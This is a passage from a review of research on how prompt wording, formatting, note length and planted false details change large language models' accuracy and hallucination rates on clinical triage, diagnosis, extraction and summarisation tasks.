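Women fared worse than men. With most of the changes, models stopped recommending a needed clinic visit more often for women than for men. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but models still wrongly advised more women to stay home. With extra white space, models made about 7% more errors for women. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. However, the men and women were different patients with different complaints, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

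The researchers also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, with software playing the patient in some versions. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average when the model read the whole case and by 7.6 when it questioned the simulated patient over several turns. These figures don't support the researchers' statement that conversation amplifies the problem. Oddly, changes as different as a swapped gender and capital letters all lowered accuracy by between five and nine points, so something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

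Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that the team's follow-up work found models fragile to changes that do not affect clinicians. That would support treating the sensitivity as a fault of the models. All four models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

### Typos, abbreviations and drug names

Other tests of surface changes found smaller effects. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models for a free-text diagnosis on 512 MedQA cases. One version of the cases used doctors' abbreviations, such as "pt" for patient and "dx" for diagnosis. For another version, a model rewrote the cases less formally, and a clinician checked 51 of them and judged them all equivalent to the originals. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, handled both versions well.

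Ten irrelevant sentences scattered through each case did more damage. The researchers then replaced every character in those sentences with a blank, which kept the length of the prompt but removed the content:

| Model | Original case | Ten irrelevant sentences | Same length in blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40.5% | 34.9% | 39.9% |

Adding white space did essentially no harm here, whereas in the MIT study it caused an 8.7-point drop on the full written cases. The two teams used different models and added the space differently, so both results could be right, but white space clearly does not always cause a large drop.

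Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, introduced typos, replaced words with others that sound alike, and removed words. They tested three models on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about a medical note. In 151 of 270 comparisons, the score improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. The comparisons are not fully independent, because they cover only 72 combinations of model, task and change, each counted once for every metric.

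Missing words did the most harm, as expected, since deleting a word can delete a fact. The results for typos and sound-alike words are more reassuring, but they don't contradict the MIT study. Joshi and colleagues compared average scores, which can stay level while some individual answers get better and others get worse, and none of their tasks involved deciding whether a patient needed care.

The wording of a question can also vary by drug name, since Zoloft and sertraline are the same medicine. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues, who found that models scored lower on MedQA and a similar question set after a swap between brand and generic names. The drop is a clear fault because the swap changes no medical fact.

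The drug names that models use depend on who is asking. In an exploratory analysis of replies that mentioned sertraline, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, found the brand name in 16.5% of replies to clinicians, 29.2% of those to caregivers and 35.3% of those to patients. Adapting to the reader is sensible, because many patients know a drug by its brand. But if a patient then uses that name in a question to a model that handles brand names less well, the answer could be worse.

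### A reassuring remark from family or friends

A message can also include someone else's opinion of how serious the problem is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested this on OpenAI's consumer health tool. They used 30 medical situations, each written once with measurements such as lab results and once without. Running the resulting 60 cases under 16 conditions gave 960 responses. The conditions combined the patient's race and gender, an obstacle to getting care, and a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms. For each response, the tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency room.

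The remark was meant as an anchor, an early suggestion that pulls later judgement towards it. Its effect depended on the kind of case. In the half of cases where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without the remark and in 32 of 240 with it, mostly towards less urgent care. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 is larger than this fourfold rise because it estimates the change in odds within a single case.

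The remark had no significant effect in cases where the only correct level called for a doctor within 48 hours or sooner. The tool recommended too little urgency in 15 of 112 responses with the remark and 20 of 112 without it.

The remark therefore mattered mainly in cases where the right level of urgency was already debatable. In those cases, only three of the 480 responses fell below the range that the physicians accepted, so nearly all the shifts towards less urgency stayed within it. The effect is less alarming than it seems from the odds ratio, but it could still lead someone to wait a day or two instead of going to the emergency room. Some influence may even be reasonable, since a relative who has seen the patient might know something useful.

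The patient's race and gender made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out effects that would matter clinically.

### Answering with a letter or in prose

In the best-known result of the ChatGPT Health test, the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergency responses. That rate comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the ketoacidosis case with lab results accounted for the other five. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such errors in 128 responses to a separate set of classic emergencies such as stroke.

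In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six newer models and varied the wording and the answer format separately. The original prompts listed symptoms and history under headings and required a letter from A to D as the answer. The new versions gave the same facts in a patient's ordinary language. A physician compared all 60 rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content.

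| Wording and form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Too little urgency, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Patients' language did not lower overall accuracy when the models answered with a letter. Accuracy was lowest when the models received patients' language and answered in prose. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and converted each prose answer into a letter.

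The 50% figure depends heavily on that conversion. Every free-text answer that counted as too low on the four emergencies was recorded as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high. Under the scoring rules, the judges had to ignore such conditions and grade the main recommendation.

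Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended the emergency room in 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but did so in all 25 when it answered in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 of 25 runs with a letter and in all 25 in prose. Two Claude models always recommended it in both formats.

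Each format produced a new response, so the experiments can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. But they do make it hard to treat the 52% as a general rate of dangerous advice. That figure also pools all 16 conditions. On the plain versions of the four emergencies, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, ChatGPT Health itself made one error in four.

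The team also tried adding an instruction to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition may be from how urgently it needs attention. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the two highest results in the study. Each result came from a single run, so they are only weak evidence that a better instruction could help.

### Different phrasings of one instruction

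Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* that clinicians are unlikely to be practised at writing prompts. They therefore collected prompts from medical doctors for a range of tasks and tested seven models, some general and some specialised, on this natural variation. They found that the models were sensitive to differences in phrasing. This test is more realistic than one that uses paraphrases generated by a model, because doctors wrote the prompts themselves.

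Sensitivity to phrasing varies between models and tasks. *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023), which describes a system that writes consultation notes, reports that GPT-4 was "not overly sensitive" to the exact instruction. But this was an impression from preliminary experiments, and the prompts could also include up to three example notes, which may have mattered more than the phrasing.

*BioPulse-QA* (2026) reports how rephrasing questions about drug labels, clinical trials and treatment guidelines changed models' scores. It uses F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when an answer leaves out right information or includes wrong information. Rephrasing raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on guidelines from 0.65 to 0.80, but lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 on drug labels from 0.91 to 0.825. Across all 12 combinations of model and document type, scores typically rose or fell by about 0.05,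 but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so the average change was under 0.01. Typos in the questions changed scores by at most 0.01.

An average near zero would mislead a clinic that uses one model for one task. However, the test used only a subset of the questions, and some of these differences could disappear in a second run.

### When more detail helps

Extraction is a good way to study instructions because researchers can run different prompts on the same notes and compare the results with human labels. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 14B, a model small enough for a laptop, extract 16 signs and symptoms from Dutch emergency reports on patients with abdominal pain.

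The minimal prompts named each finding, listed the permitted answers and included the labelling rules that two emergency physicians also received. The optimised prompts added whatever had improved the results on 100 practice reports. The researchers then compared the prompts on 236 other reports:

| | Minimal prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of true findings the model reported) | 0.810 | 0.859 |
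| Specificity (share of absent findings it left out) | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy | 0.910 | 0.929 |

The share of findings missed therefore fell from 19% to about 14%. A separate program that used the extracted findings to predict appendicitis also improved. Its chance of ranking a patient with appendicitis above one without it rose from 87.1% to 91.1%, close to the 91.7% and 92.4% it reached with the two physicians' labels. That comparison covered only 68 patients.

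Added detail helped most when it explained what to look for. For example, Dutch doctors may write "N+ V−" for a patient who has nausea but no vomiting. After the prompt explained this notation, the model's sensitivity for nausea rose from 0.74 to 0.91.

Adding detail that did not define the finding helped less reliably. On the practice reports, adding a professional persona to the prompt lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.74 on the question of whether pain had moved to the lower right abdomen. The model caught as many true cases as before but wrongly reported the movement in many more patients. An explanation about fever, though relevant, also lowered accuracy, from 0.85 to 0.79. The researchers left these additions out of the final prompts.

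The model made some errors under both prompts. It had to classify the onset of pain as sudden or gradual, or answer "not reported" if the report did not mention it, but it sometimes inferred an onset when none was given. Accuracy on this question rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, while the physicians reached 0.96 and 0.98. Schipper and colleagues write that the model did not hallucinate features outside the permitted answers. Its answers did keep to that format, but an onset that the report never mentions is unsupported content, which counts as a hallucination under a broader definition.

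### Wording or chance?

*Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients* (Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2024) is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a prompt from chance. In late 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4 a file of 54,569 emergency notes about accidents on bicycles, scooters and similar devices. They asked whether each patient had worn a helmet and compared the answers with a simple text search. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

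| Prompt | Content | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Low detail | The question alone | 0.74 |
| Intermediate detail | The question and a few example phrases | 0.53 |
| High detail | The question and all the search terms | 1.00 |

With the low-detail prompt, ChatGPT classed 4,072 patients as wearing a helmet when the search had found that they were not, often because it mishandled words such as "unhelmeted". With the intermediate prompt, it identified only 532 of the 5,082 helmet wearers. It missed 1,614 notes that said "helmeted" and 865 that said "wearing a helmet". Neither phrase was among the prompt's four examples for helmet wearers. The prompt asked ChatGPT to consider other phrases too, but the examples seem to have narrowed what it looked for.

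ChatGPT's perfect score mostly shows that it could follow a list, because it had received the same terms as the search program. Compiling the list took about four hours, and after that the researchers could have used the ordinary search alone.

Burford and colleagues also ran the same high-detail prompt on five different days. In three of those runs, the model classed nearly half of the unhelmeted patients (about 2,900) as wearing helmets. Kappa across the five runs was still 0.91, because most notes did not give the patient's helmet status and the model classed those the same way in every run. They ran the low-detail and intermediate prompts only once each, so they can't tell how much of the difference between prompts came from the wording.

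The three bad runs matched on every note. This may mean that ChatGPT wrote the same faulty search program each time instead of reading the notes individually. If so, the study provides little evidence of how wording affects a model that reads one note at a time.

In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) had a much newer model, GPT-5.2, look for 17 kinds of symptom and sign in 100 neurology notes. To check the effect of the prompt, they reran ten of the notes with longer or shorter rules, longer or shorter definitions, and different temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

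| What changed | F1 scores |
|---|---|
| Rules, long or short | 0.590, 0.609 |
| Definitions, long or short | 0.601, 0.633 |
| Temperature 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.590, 0.638, 0.609 |

The shorter versions scored slightly higher, but temperature made at least as much difference as either change in wording. If a symptom occurs in only one of the ten notes, whether the model finds it can change the average F1 over 17 categories by up to 0.059, more than any difference in the table. Hier and colleagues reasonably conclude that the results do not depend strongly on one wording, but a test this small could not have detected a modest effect.

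A more specific instruction might help with some of the errors on the full 100 notes. GPT-5.2 missed 22 findings and reported 83 that were not in the human reference labels. The researchers judged 45 of the 83 to be probably correct and found no clear hallucinations. Of the rest, 16 involved negation or a resolved symptom, such as counting "no ataxia" as ataxia, and in four the model inferred a symptom from a medication. Hier and colleagues suggest a rule against inferring symptoms from medication alone, but that would address only those four. Under a strict definition, reporting a symptom explicitly documented as absent would also be a hallucination.

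### Why a better prompt may not work elsewhere

Prompts tend to score best on the notes used to develop them. In the Dutch study, the optimised prompt raised sensitivity for nausea by 0.27 on the practice reports but by 0.17 on the new ones. For frequent urination, which was rare, the gain shrank from 0.50 to 0.29. The researchers kept a professional persona in the prompt for the type of pain because it had raised accuracy from 0.96 to 0.97 on the practice reports. On the new reports, accuracy was 0.95 without the persona and 0.94 with it. Choosing the version that scores best on the practice reports will keep some changes that helped there only by chance.

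These new reports still came from the same hospital. An explanation of "N+" would be useless or even misleading at a hospital where doctors use other abbreviations. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that results varied across sets of clinical notes, partly because the notes differed in syntax, length and format.

That study also chose the best prompt separately for each model before comparing ten medical models with the general models they came from. Without worked examples, only three of the ten medical models won more often than they lost. Across all the comparisons, the medical models won 28%, tied 36% and lost 36%. If all the models had shared one prompt, an apparent benefit of medical training could have come from a prompt that happened to suit the medical model. A hospital that changes models faces the same problem,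 because a prompt tuned for the old model may not suit the new one, even on the same notes.

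## Do longer notes lead to more errors?

Hospital notes have grown much longer since the 2000s. Whether a longer note leads a model to make more errors depends largely on what the extra text contains, because irrelevant sentences can lower the model's accuracy.

### Why clinical notes are long

A 2009 law gave American hospitals and clinics financial incentives to adopt electronic records. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) measured how notes changed over the next decade at an academic medical centre in Oregon. Across 2.7 million outpatient notes, the median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Notes also became more repetitive, as the median share of words that matched the same author's previous note on the patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

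In the 2018 notes, clinicians typed only 29.4% of the text. Templates, which insert standard phrases and data such as medication lists, supplied 55.9%, and copying supplied 14.7%. Templates added almost four times as much text as copying, although copy and paste is often blamed for note bloat, the lengthening of notes with copied, templated and automatically inserted text.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, counted repetition more broadly at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system. They treated any run of ten words as duplicate if it had already appeared in the patient's record, whoever wrote it. In 104 million notes from 2015 to 2020, 50.1% of the words were duplicates, and almost half of those came from another author's note. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.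 Part of that rise may be artificial, because the dataset began in January 2015 and the first notes had little earlier text to match.

Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a rational response to badly designed software. Each visit requires a new document, and clinicians rarely have time to read all the old ones, so they copy whatever still matters into the latest note. Billing rules that demand detailed documentation probably contribute too. In Oregon, trainees' notes were 26.3% longer than other clinicians' after adjustment for factors such as visit type. *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider’s documentation change?* reports that cancer clinicians' progress notes grew by about 500 characters after patients gained access to them, although notes from first visits did not change significantly.

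The trend has continued in at least one intensive care unit at the Oregon centre. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) found that trainee doctors' daily notes grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022, while the copied share of the text rose from 42% to 56%. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of the notes and found at least one error in 86% of those notes. Most of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention.

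The number of errors was not significantly associated with note length. Outdated statements were somewhat more common where more of the text was copied. All of these errors were in the record itself, so a model could repeat them even in a faithful summary.

### What the extra text contains

The phone note about the woman with the swollen calf could double in length in several ways. The clinic's software could add padding by pasting in last year's visit and a page of standard safety advice. The nurse could ask more questions and record a relevant fact, such as that the woman's brother once had a blood clot. Or the woman could be sicker, with kidney failure and a fever that the nurse would also need to record.

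A note can be longer because it has more padding, includes more relevant facts or describes a sicker patient, and each of these should affect a model differently. Padding gives the model more text to search and more chances to be distracted. A relevant fact should help if the model can use it. A sicker patient is harder to diagnose or summarise however concise the note is. A study that records only the word count can't separate these effects, so to isolate the effect of padding, researchers have to add text to a record without changing the facts about the patient.

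### Padding 300 hospital records

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had seven open models read the notes from each of 300 hospital admissions and write the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened in hospital. The admissions came from a database that predates AI-written notes. The researchers compared the models' text with what the patients' own clinicians had written.

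They inserted extra notes, usually about 200 words long, at random points in the record. The inserted text made up between 5% and 50% of the final record. One version of each record received AI-written summaries of the notes up to that point. Two others received text copied from earlier notes, either problem lists and plans or random snippets. A fourth received template text that contained no facts about the patient. The insertion points were the same in every version, and the copied and template text matched the AI summaries in length.

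Adding copied text or templates had little effect on the quality of the output, even when it doubled the length of the record. Adding AI summaries lowered the quality, and generally lowered it more as more text was inserted. At the 50% insertion level, a model judge rated the main model's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied snippets, and 0.43 points lower than with templates.

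This effect was modest, about half the size of the ordinary variation between two runs on the same record, but it was consistent across models. When inserted text made up 25% of the record, all seven models' outputs had less word overlap with the clinicians' version if the inserted text was AI summaries than if it was copied problem lists.

The table shows how the main model's output differed between those two kinds of padding. Word overlap is scored from 0 to 100, and the claims are checked against the clinicians' version.

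| AI summaries compared with copied problem lists | 10% inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (points) | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Number of claims | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Share of claims supported (points) | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Share of claims contradicted (points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Rated accuracy (1 to 5) | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

The decline must come from the content of the AI summaries rather than their AI wording, because word overlap changed by no more than 0.07 points when a model rewrote the copied problem lists in its own words. The researchers had told the model that wrote the summaries to prefer supporting detail over repeating the main points, and the outputs based on those summaries contained more claims. The summaries probably made minor details more prominent, which led the models to include them.

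The judge compared each claim with the clinicians' summary rather than the full record, so it would count a true detail that the clinicians had left out as unsupported. The fall in supported claims therefore does not measure hallucination. Contradicted claims are closer to hallucinations, and their share barely changed.

The templates are the best test of length alone, and their small effect suggests that length was not much of a problem for these models. The original records ran to as many as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some of the doubled ones were very long. However, text with no facts about the patient may be unusually easy to ignore. The original records also contained some copied text, so the experiment tested adding bloat to records that already had some. It did not test removing existing bloat, which tools such as TRACE attempt.

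### A possible diagnosis that spreads

An AI-written note can also distort a record without inventing a fact. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a patient asks many times whether a cancer has returned, so the doctor writes that this is unlikely. A model could misread the comment as a sign that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence. The researchers call this a diagnostic overcall, meaning a possible diagnosis that the record does not support.

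The test of whether overcalls spread used a diagnosis that was absent from the record. A model added it to an existing passage as an unconfirmed possibility. The control record had the same AI-rewritten passage without the added diagnosis. An overcall counted as spreading if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control.

The main model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, carried the diagnosis into 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it rarely does, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the five other models scored, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. Summaries that included the diagnosis almost always kept it as a possibility, and they described it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases.

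Longer overcalls seemed to spread more. When a different model wrote them, the rates for Gemma fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, but that model typically added only five or six words, compared with 16 in the main experiment. Among additions of seven to 12 words, the rates were almost the same whichever model wrote them.

The two models rated most accurate on the original records repeated overcalls most often. This is consistent with the instructions, which told every model to write only from the notes and to keep any uncertainty they expressed. A summary that repeated "possible pneumonia" from the record was following those instructions. The error was already in the record, so repeating it would not be a hallucination if the term covers only content that is not in the source.

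General quality scores failed to detect the problem. Only two of the 70 comparisons between altered and control records showed a statistically significant change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the model judge on 22 about whether the diagnosis had spread. But the clinician considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses real overcalls and most of the others reasonable given the record. The researchers had searched each record for the diagnosis using its name in billing codes and a list of synonyms, so they could miss a condition that the notes described in other words. The 24.6% and 16.1% figures therefore probably include some diagnoses that were not errors.

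Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls spread, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers deliberately selected equal numbers of pairs with and without spread, so the results don't show how often overcalls usually spread. The experiment also did not vary the length of the surrounding text, as experiments that plant false details in short and long vignettes do, so it can't show whether overcalls spread more easily in bloated records.

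### Comparing short and long records

Other studies compare records that already differed in length. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-sentence summaries for 99 emergency visits from notes about each patient's previous hospital stay. Emergency physicians then rated the summaries. The notes averaged 5,598 words per patient, and the correlation between their total length and the summaries' accuracy was 0.053, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 99 visits, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.25.

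Summaries were more accurate when the admission note, which gives the patient's history and examination, was longer, but less complete when the progress note was longer. The paper omits the minus sign from the second correlation.

GPT-4o first selected which notes to read, and it selected the progress note in only 19.2% of cases. The reported p-value fits a calculation that covered nearly all the visits, so a wordy progress note can't have confused the model in most of them. The physicians who rated the summaries did receive the progress note, and a longer note gave them more facts that they could mark as missing. The patients with longer notes may also have been sicker.

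Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, found a large drop on long records. They tested LiteMedDoc, a system built on a small Llama model, on 403 heart-bypass patients. The scores measure how closely its summaries matched those that clinicians had written:

| Length of record | Patients | Shared four-word sequences (BLEU-4) | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) |
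|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,000 words | 86 | 21.08 | 45.53 |
| 3,001 to 5,000 words | 237 | 14.02 | 39.60 |
| Over 5,000 words | 80 | 5.94 | 29.10 |

However, the system condensed the records before giving them to the model, most of them to roughly 1,800 to 2,300 words, so the length of the model's input probably varied much less than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues note that long records usually mean complications or a prolonged stay. Such cases are harder to condense and give a clinician more events to choose from, so even two good summaries may have fewer words in common. The scores do not show how much of the drop came from hallucinations or omissions.

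In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether each of 380 notes showed any of 29 conditions. The open models did better on long notes than on short ones, while the four commercial models did about equally well on both.

Repetition may help with this task, because a model that misses a condition in one sentence can find it in another. Some of the improvement could also occur because longer notes describe patients with more conditions, since a model that answers yes too readily would then be right more often. That would raise precision, the share of yes answers that are correct, but would not directly explain why the open models also found a larger share of the true conditions.

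A simple invented example shows how illness can make length look harmful. Suppose a model is right in 90% of simple cases and 70% of complex ones, whatever the length of the note, and that complex cases usually have long notes:

| | Short notes | Long notes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 72 of 80 right | 18 of 20 right |
| Complex cases | 14 of 20 right | 56 of 80 right |
| All cases | 86 of 100 right | 74 of 100 right |

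Accuracy is 12 points lower on long notes, although length has no effect, so shortening the notes would not help. Researchers could also miss real effects. If long notes contain both padding that harms accuracy and facts that improve it, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, like the one in the emergency study. Researchers can try to adjust for how ill each patient was, but they could still mistake the effect of any part of the illness they fail to measure for an effect of length.

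### When the model's own reasoning is long

Comparing the same case under two conditions avoids much of this difficulty. Wu and colleagues did this, but they studied the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than the length of the note. Of the 95 models they tested, 82 scored lower when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly.

For four of the models, the researchers divided each task's cases into ten groups by the length of the reasoning and compared scores with and without reasoning on the same cases. The relative loss from reasoning grew with length, from roughly 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for Me-LLaMA-70B. Direct answers also tended to score lower on cases with long reasoning, which suggests that those cases were harder, but their scores fell much less.

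Difficulty therefore does not seem to explain the whole loss. But limiting reasoning would not necessarily help. The researchers did not control how much each model wrote, and a model that has already misread a note may write more as a result. The finding is also weak evidence about long notes, since a short note can lead to a long chain of thought.

### More test results, in a different order

Extra text can also be information that a doctor would want. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested this with the records of 2,400 patients who had one of four causes of abdominal pain. Three models based on Llama 2 received each patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, and had to give a diagnosis.

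The models usually did best with the history and only one of the other three. Llama 2 Chat was 21.6 points more accurate on pancreatitis with only laboratory results added to the history than with everything, and 18.5 points more accurate on inflamed gallbladders with only imaging added. Part of the gain may come from a bias towards one answer. A model given pancreas enzymes and no scan may name pancreatitis more often, which would raise its accuracy for patients who have pancreatitis and lower it for others. The finding would also be hard to use, because a doctor would need to suspect the right disease before choosing what to show the model.

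Hager and colleagues put the examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order, without changing their content. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points, while no model's accuracy on appendicitis varied by more than one point. The best order depended on both the model and the disease, so no fixed order would have solved the problem.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were so weak. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 50.1% of high laboratory values as high, even when given the normal range. Removing the normal results generally improved the diagnoses, which makes sense for models that misread laboratory results so often.

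Newer evidence on the amount of text is more encouraging. The commercial models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested performed consistently across note lengths, and the 2026 models in the padding experiment performed well with twice as much text. Neither study changed the order of a patient's results, so they can't show whether newer models are less sensitive to order.

### Text in the middle and text left out

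Order may matter partly because models do not use all parts of a long text equally well. Liu and colleagues cite *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 study from outside medicine, which found that models recover information least reliably from the middle of a text. Hospital records usually run in date order, so an allergic reaction on day five of a ten-day stay would appear near the middle. Padding could make this worse by moving an important fact from near the end of the record towards the middle.

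Position can't explain why AI summaries did more harm than copied text in the padding experiment, because both went into the same positions. Hager and colleagues found that the order of the information mattered, but their results don't show that the middle was the worst place.

A model can also find a fact but assign it to the wrong time. In early trials of the emergency summaries, GPT-4o presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. Golchini and colleagues added three example cases to the prompt, which made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

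Truncation is a more basic problem. Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can process at once, so software has to reject a longer record, split it or cut off the part that does not fit. Keeping only the beginning of a hospital record leaves out the latest notes, while keeping only the end may leave out why the patient came in. The resulting summary can read well even when important facts are missing, and rewording the prompt cannot recover them.

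In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, three notes exceeded GPT-4's input limit. Each note had 29 questions, so 87 questions went unanswered and the failure was visible. A system that silently shortened the notes would have returned 87 answers, some of which could have been wrong because the relevant sentence had been cut.

Older models accepted much less text at once. The models in *Question-answering system extracts information on injection drug use from clinical notes* (Mahbub, Goethert and colleagues, 2024) accepted only 512 tokens, including the question. A 20-token question left 492 for the note. The researchers split longer notes into overlapping pieces, each starting 128 tokens after the start of the previous one, so a 1,500-token note became nine pieces.

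In one study, note length reportedly did not affect performance, even though the test notes ranged from 30 to 5,747 words. Splitting the notes into pieces suited the task because a single sentence usually contained the answer. It would work less well for a summary that has to connect a bleeding ulcer in one piece with a blood-thinning drug in another.

Limits on input length are now far higher, as the padded records show, but some patients' histories are still too long. The average patient record at Penn Medicine had 16,826 words, and the longest had about 6.6 million. Software that draws on a history of that size has to select or condense the text first, and the model can't use any important fact that this step leaves out, however capable it is.

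## Does the content of a prompt cause hallucination?

A prompt can mislead a model in two ways. It may contain a false detail, which the model then repeats and elaborates on. Or it may be entirely true but include an irrelevant detail that leads the model to a wrong answer, even though the model invents nothing.

Suppose the nurse's phone note about the woman with the swollen calf also said that a "Dellacourt test" was positive, although no such test exists. If the model explained that a positive Dellacourt test points to a blood clot, it would be hallucinating. The sister's greyhound, however, is real. Mentioning it might lead the model to give the wrong advice, but the model would hallucinate only if it made up details, such as that the woman had strained her calf while walking the dog.

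There is strong evidence that false details in a prompt cause hallucinations and that irrelevant details lower accuracy. It is much less clear whether irrelevant details also cause hallucinations, because most experiments that add them have scored the final answer without checking for invented content.

### One made-up detail per case

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to false details in a prompt. They wrote 300 patient cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and had physicians validate them. They tested six models under three conditions: with standard settings, with a warning in the prompt, and with the temperature at 0, the least random setting. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated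 detail.

On average, the models did so in 66% of cases without the warning and 44% with it. GPT-4o did best, and the warning cut its rate from 53% to 23%. Omar and colleagues also report a range of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods, but this range can't include the responses with the warning, since GPT-4o's rate with it was 23%.

Lowering the temperature did not significantly improve results. This is expected, because a lower temperature makes a model give its most likely response more often, and here that response was usually to accept the detail.

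The planted details almost certainly caused these hallucinations, because a model would not discuss a nonexistent disease unless the prompt had mentioned it. But the rates don't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because every case contained a planted detail. They also leave out anything else the models made up.

Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content, and the short versions had slightly higher odds of a hallucination. This may be because a made-up test takes up more of a short case, leaving the model with less else to discuss. Cutting a case down to its medical terms would not remove the problem either, because a made-up disease looks like a medical term.

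The difference between the short and long versions was small, though, and the comparison may not have been fully paired. The researchers report 5,400 responses, which is the number six models would give if each answered 300 cases once under each of three conditions. Each model therefore can't have read both versions of all 300 cases. If the short and long versions came from different cases, differences between the cases could explain some of the result.

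On the same kind of test, the newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning in the prompt but much better with one. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, found that without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate dropped to 7.67%, which would be 23 cases out of 300. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 could detect most of the fabricated details but did not check for them unless the prompt gave it a reason to.

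Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used the same method in orthodontics. They gave five models 100 questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported. They object to judging models by a plain count of hallucinations, because a clinician acting on a fabricated treatment protocol is very different from one relying on a fabricated citation. The same objection applies to the 66% and 65% figures, which may count a response that briefly repeats the name of a fictional blood test the same as one that recommends treatment because of it.

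### False advice in hospital notes

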